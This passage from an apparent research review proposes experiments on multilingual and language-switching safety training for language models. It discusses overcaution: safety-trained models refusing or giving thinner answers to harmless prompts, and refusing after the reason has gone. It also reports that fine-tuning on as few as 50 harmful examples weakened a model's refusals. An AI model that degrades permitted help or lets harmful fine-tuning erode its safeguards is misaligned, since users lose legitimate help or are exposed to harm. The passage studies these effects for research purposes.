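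Some current open models already do well on these single messages, so the large gaps in older 8-billion-parameter models are not inevitable. On the same test, Qwen3.5-27B gave harmful replies to 0.4% of the translated prompts and refused 3.5% of the harmless ones.

Safety training can make a model's answers less helpful in ways that refusal counts miss. In *Who Pays More for Safety?*, Yoon, Park and Ritter (2026) compared four large open models with versions whose refusal direction they had removed. They gave both versions harmless prompts that looked sensitive, in English and five other languages, and a judge chose the more helpful answer. The judge preferred the version without the refusal direction more often in the other languages than in English, even on tests where refusal rates hardly differed. In many of those cases, the original model had given less practical detail. Comparisons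 of training methods should therefore measure the quality of answers to harmless prompts in each language, as well as refusals.

### How further training can weaken refusals

Developers often adapt a model after its safety training, for example to improve its Swahili. *LLM Safety Alignment in Low-Resource Languages* (2026), a literature review, cites work by Upadhayay and Behzadan (2025) in which training on a new language weakened safety even though the data were harmless.

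In preliminary work from the Cohere Labs community, volunteers trained Tiny Aya on deliberately harmful examples and tested it on code-switched prompts. Its safety weakened after as few as 50 examples, though the effect depended heavily on a setting that controls how strongly the training changes the model's behaviour. With the setting at 32, harmful replies rose sharply after 50 examples, while at 2 they stayed much lower.

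About 44% to 45% of replies from the models trained on English were neither refusals nor clearly harmful answers. The volunteers describe their work as ongoing, and it is best read as a warning that comparisons of training methods should repeat each run with several settings.

### Training a model to keep and drop rules

Training on single messages does not teach a model to apply what was said in an earlier turn. *StateWise* addresses this with formatting rules, such as a word limit, that the user adds, changes or withdraws during a conversation. Before training, Llama-3.1-8B followed 88.7% of the rules in force at the first turn and 65.3% at the eighth. Forgetting may not explain the whole decline, because conversations began with one or two rules and could later have three in force.

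The researchers first taught the model to write a list of current and withdrawn rules before each reply. On conversations similar to its training data, it wrote exactly the right list 92% of the time. But writing the list did not make the model obey it. On a test that included new kinds of rules, it followed withdrawn rules nearly twice as often as before (0.246, up from 0.130).

Training then continued with DPO on 931 pairs of the model's own replies. In most pairs, one reply still followed a withdrawn rule and the other handled all the rules correctly. The table compares the original model with the fully trained one.

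| Test | Current rules followed, before | Current rules followed, after | Withdrawn rules followed, before | Withdrawn rules followed, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Includes new kinds of rules | 0.799 | 0.834 | 0.130 | 0.094 |
| Familiar kinds of rules | 0.795 | 0.904 | 0.110 | 0.042 |

Across the trained versions, the share of current rules followed rose by 4 to 9 points at each turn. The training also lowered the model's score on a general test of following instructions from 0.725 to 0.660.

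Swapping half the labels at random removed the benefit, so extra training alone did not produce it. When the training pairs only penalised breaking a current rule, the model also followed withdrawn rules more often. For the dog example, this suggests that training should include conversations where the model should answer as well as ones where it should refuse. Otherwise the model may learn to keep refusing after the reason to refuse has gone. However, the rules in *StateWise* were about format, and none of its tests changed language.

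### A comparison with equal amounts of data

No published study seems to have compared single messages, conversations in one language and conversations that switch languages as training data for safety. A fair comparison would use the same scenarios in four training sets.

| Training set | How the dog example would appear |
|---|---|
| English single messages | The threat and the question in one English message |
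| Multilingual single messages | The same message in one of six languages |
| One-language conversations | The threat in one turn and the question in a later turn, both in the same language |
| Switching conversations | The threat in one language and the question in another |

In every training set, half the examples would teach the model to refuse a question after a threat, and the other half would teach it to answer the same question after a neutral conversation history. Researchers would train only on the final reply. The sets would have the same number of examples and about the same total length of final replies, but the amount of computation would still differ because earlier turns make conversations longer to process.

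The two conversation sets can use the same translated turns. One set would pair a Swahili threat with a Swahili question, and the other would pair it with a question in another language, such as Arabic. Each language would appear equally often in the earlier turns and in the last message, so any difference between the two sets would come from how the languages were combined. In both sets, the final reply should be in the language of the last message, because the reply language can itself affect refusals.

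Training on mixed languages will probably help. Rooryck, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Feeding BabyLMs Macaroni*, trained small models on text that mixed English, Dutch and Chinese. The models represented translations more similarly, and this lasted through later training on text in one language at a time. Oh and colleagues used 1,079 English–Korean preference pairs to teach a model which language to reply in. After this training, its success on one kind of English–Chinese prompt rose from 32.5% to 48.0%, although it had not trained on that combination.

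*Introducing Code-Switched Contexts to Cognitively-Inspired Bilingual Model Training* (2026) reports that mixing languages during training generally improved performance with English and Dutch but hurt it with English and Chinese. A test that used only related languages could therefore give too favourable a result.

Researchers should keep some language pairs out of the training data and use them for testing. Six languages form 15 pairs. With English, Spanish, Portuguese, Chinese, Arabic and Swahili, they could hold out switches in both directions for Spanish–Portuguese, Chinese–Arabic and English–Swahili. This removes one pair for each language, so the languages remain equally common in training. The model would still learn from all six languages but never see a switch within a held-out pair. A separate test could leave out a language altogether.

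After training, researchers would run the eight-version conversation test on the held-out pairs, along with unrelated harmless requests and safe questions that resemble harmful ones. They should run the same tests on the original model and on a version that received only harmless multilingual training, because further training alone can weaken refusals. They could also test Aziz and colleagues' method of resetting the refusal threshold to measure how much they can gain without changing the weights.

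| Result | What it would imply |
|---|---|
| English single messages work as well as the other sets | Refusal training transfers well, and these languages need no safety data of their own |
| Multilingual single messages improve on English, but conversations add nothing | The main problem is weak refusals in some languages |
| One-language conversations improve on single messages, but switching adds nothing | The model needs practice at using earlier turns, and what it learns carries across languages |
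| Switching conversations work best, including on held-out pairs | The switch causes a loss that training can reduce, and the improvement is general |
| Switching conversations work best only on the pairs in training | The model has learned particular combinations of languages |

Training on language switches supports the fourth result only if it reduces the switch cost, meaning the gap in safety between one-language and switched conversations, as well as raising refusals. If the model becomes more careful by the same amount in both kinds of conversation, it might only have received better general safety training.

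The last result would be a practical problem because a chatbot that supports 50 languages has 2,450 possible language switches (50 × 49, counting each direction separately), and developers could hardly train on all of them.

The neutral histories would also show whether training on switches had taught the model to treat a change of language as a warning sign. If so, the model would refuse more questions after a user had calmly asked in English how to talk to a neighbour and then switched to Swahili. That would make it less useful to people who change languages in ordinary conversation.
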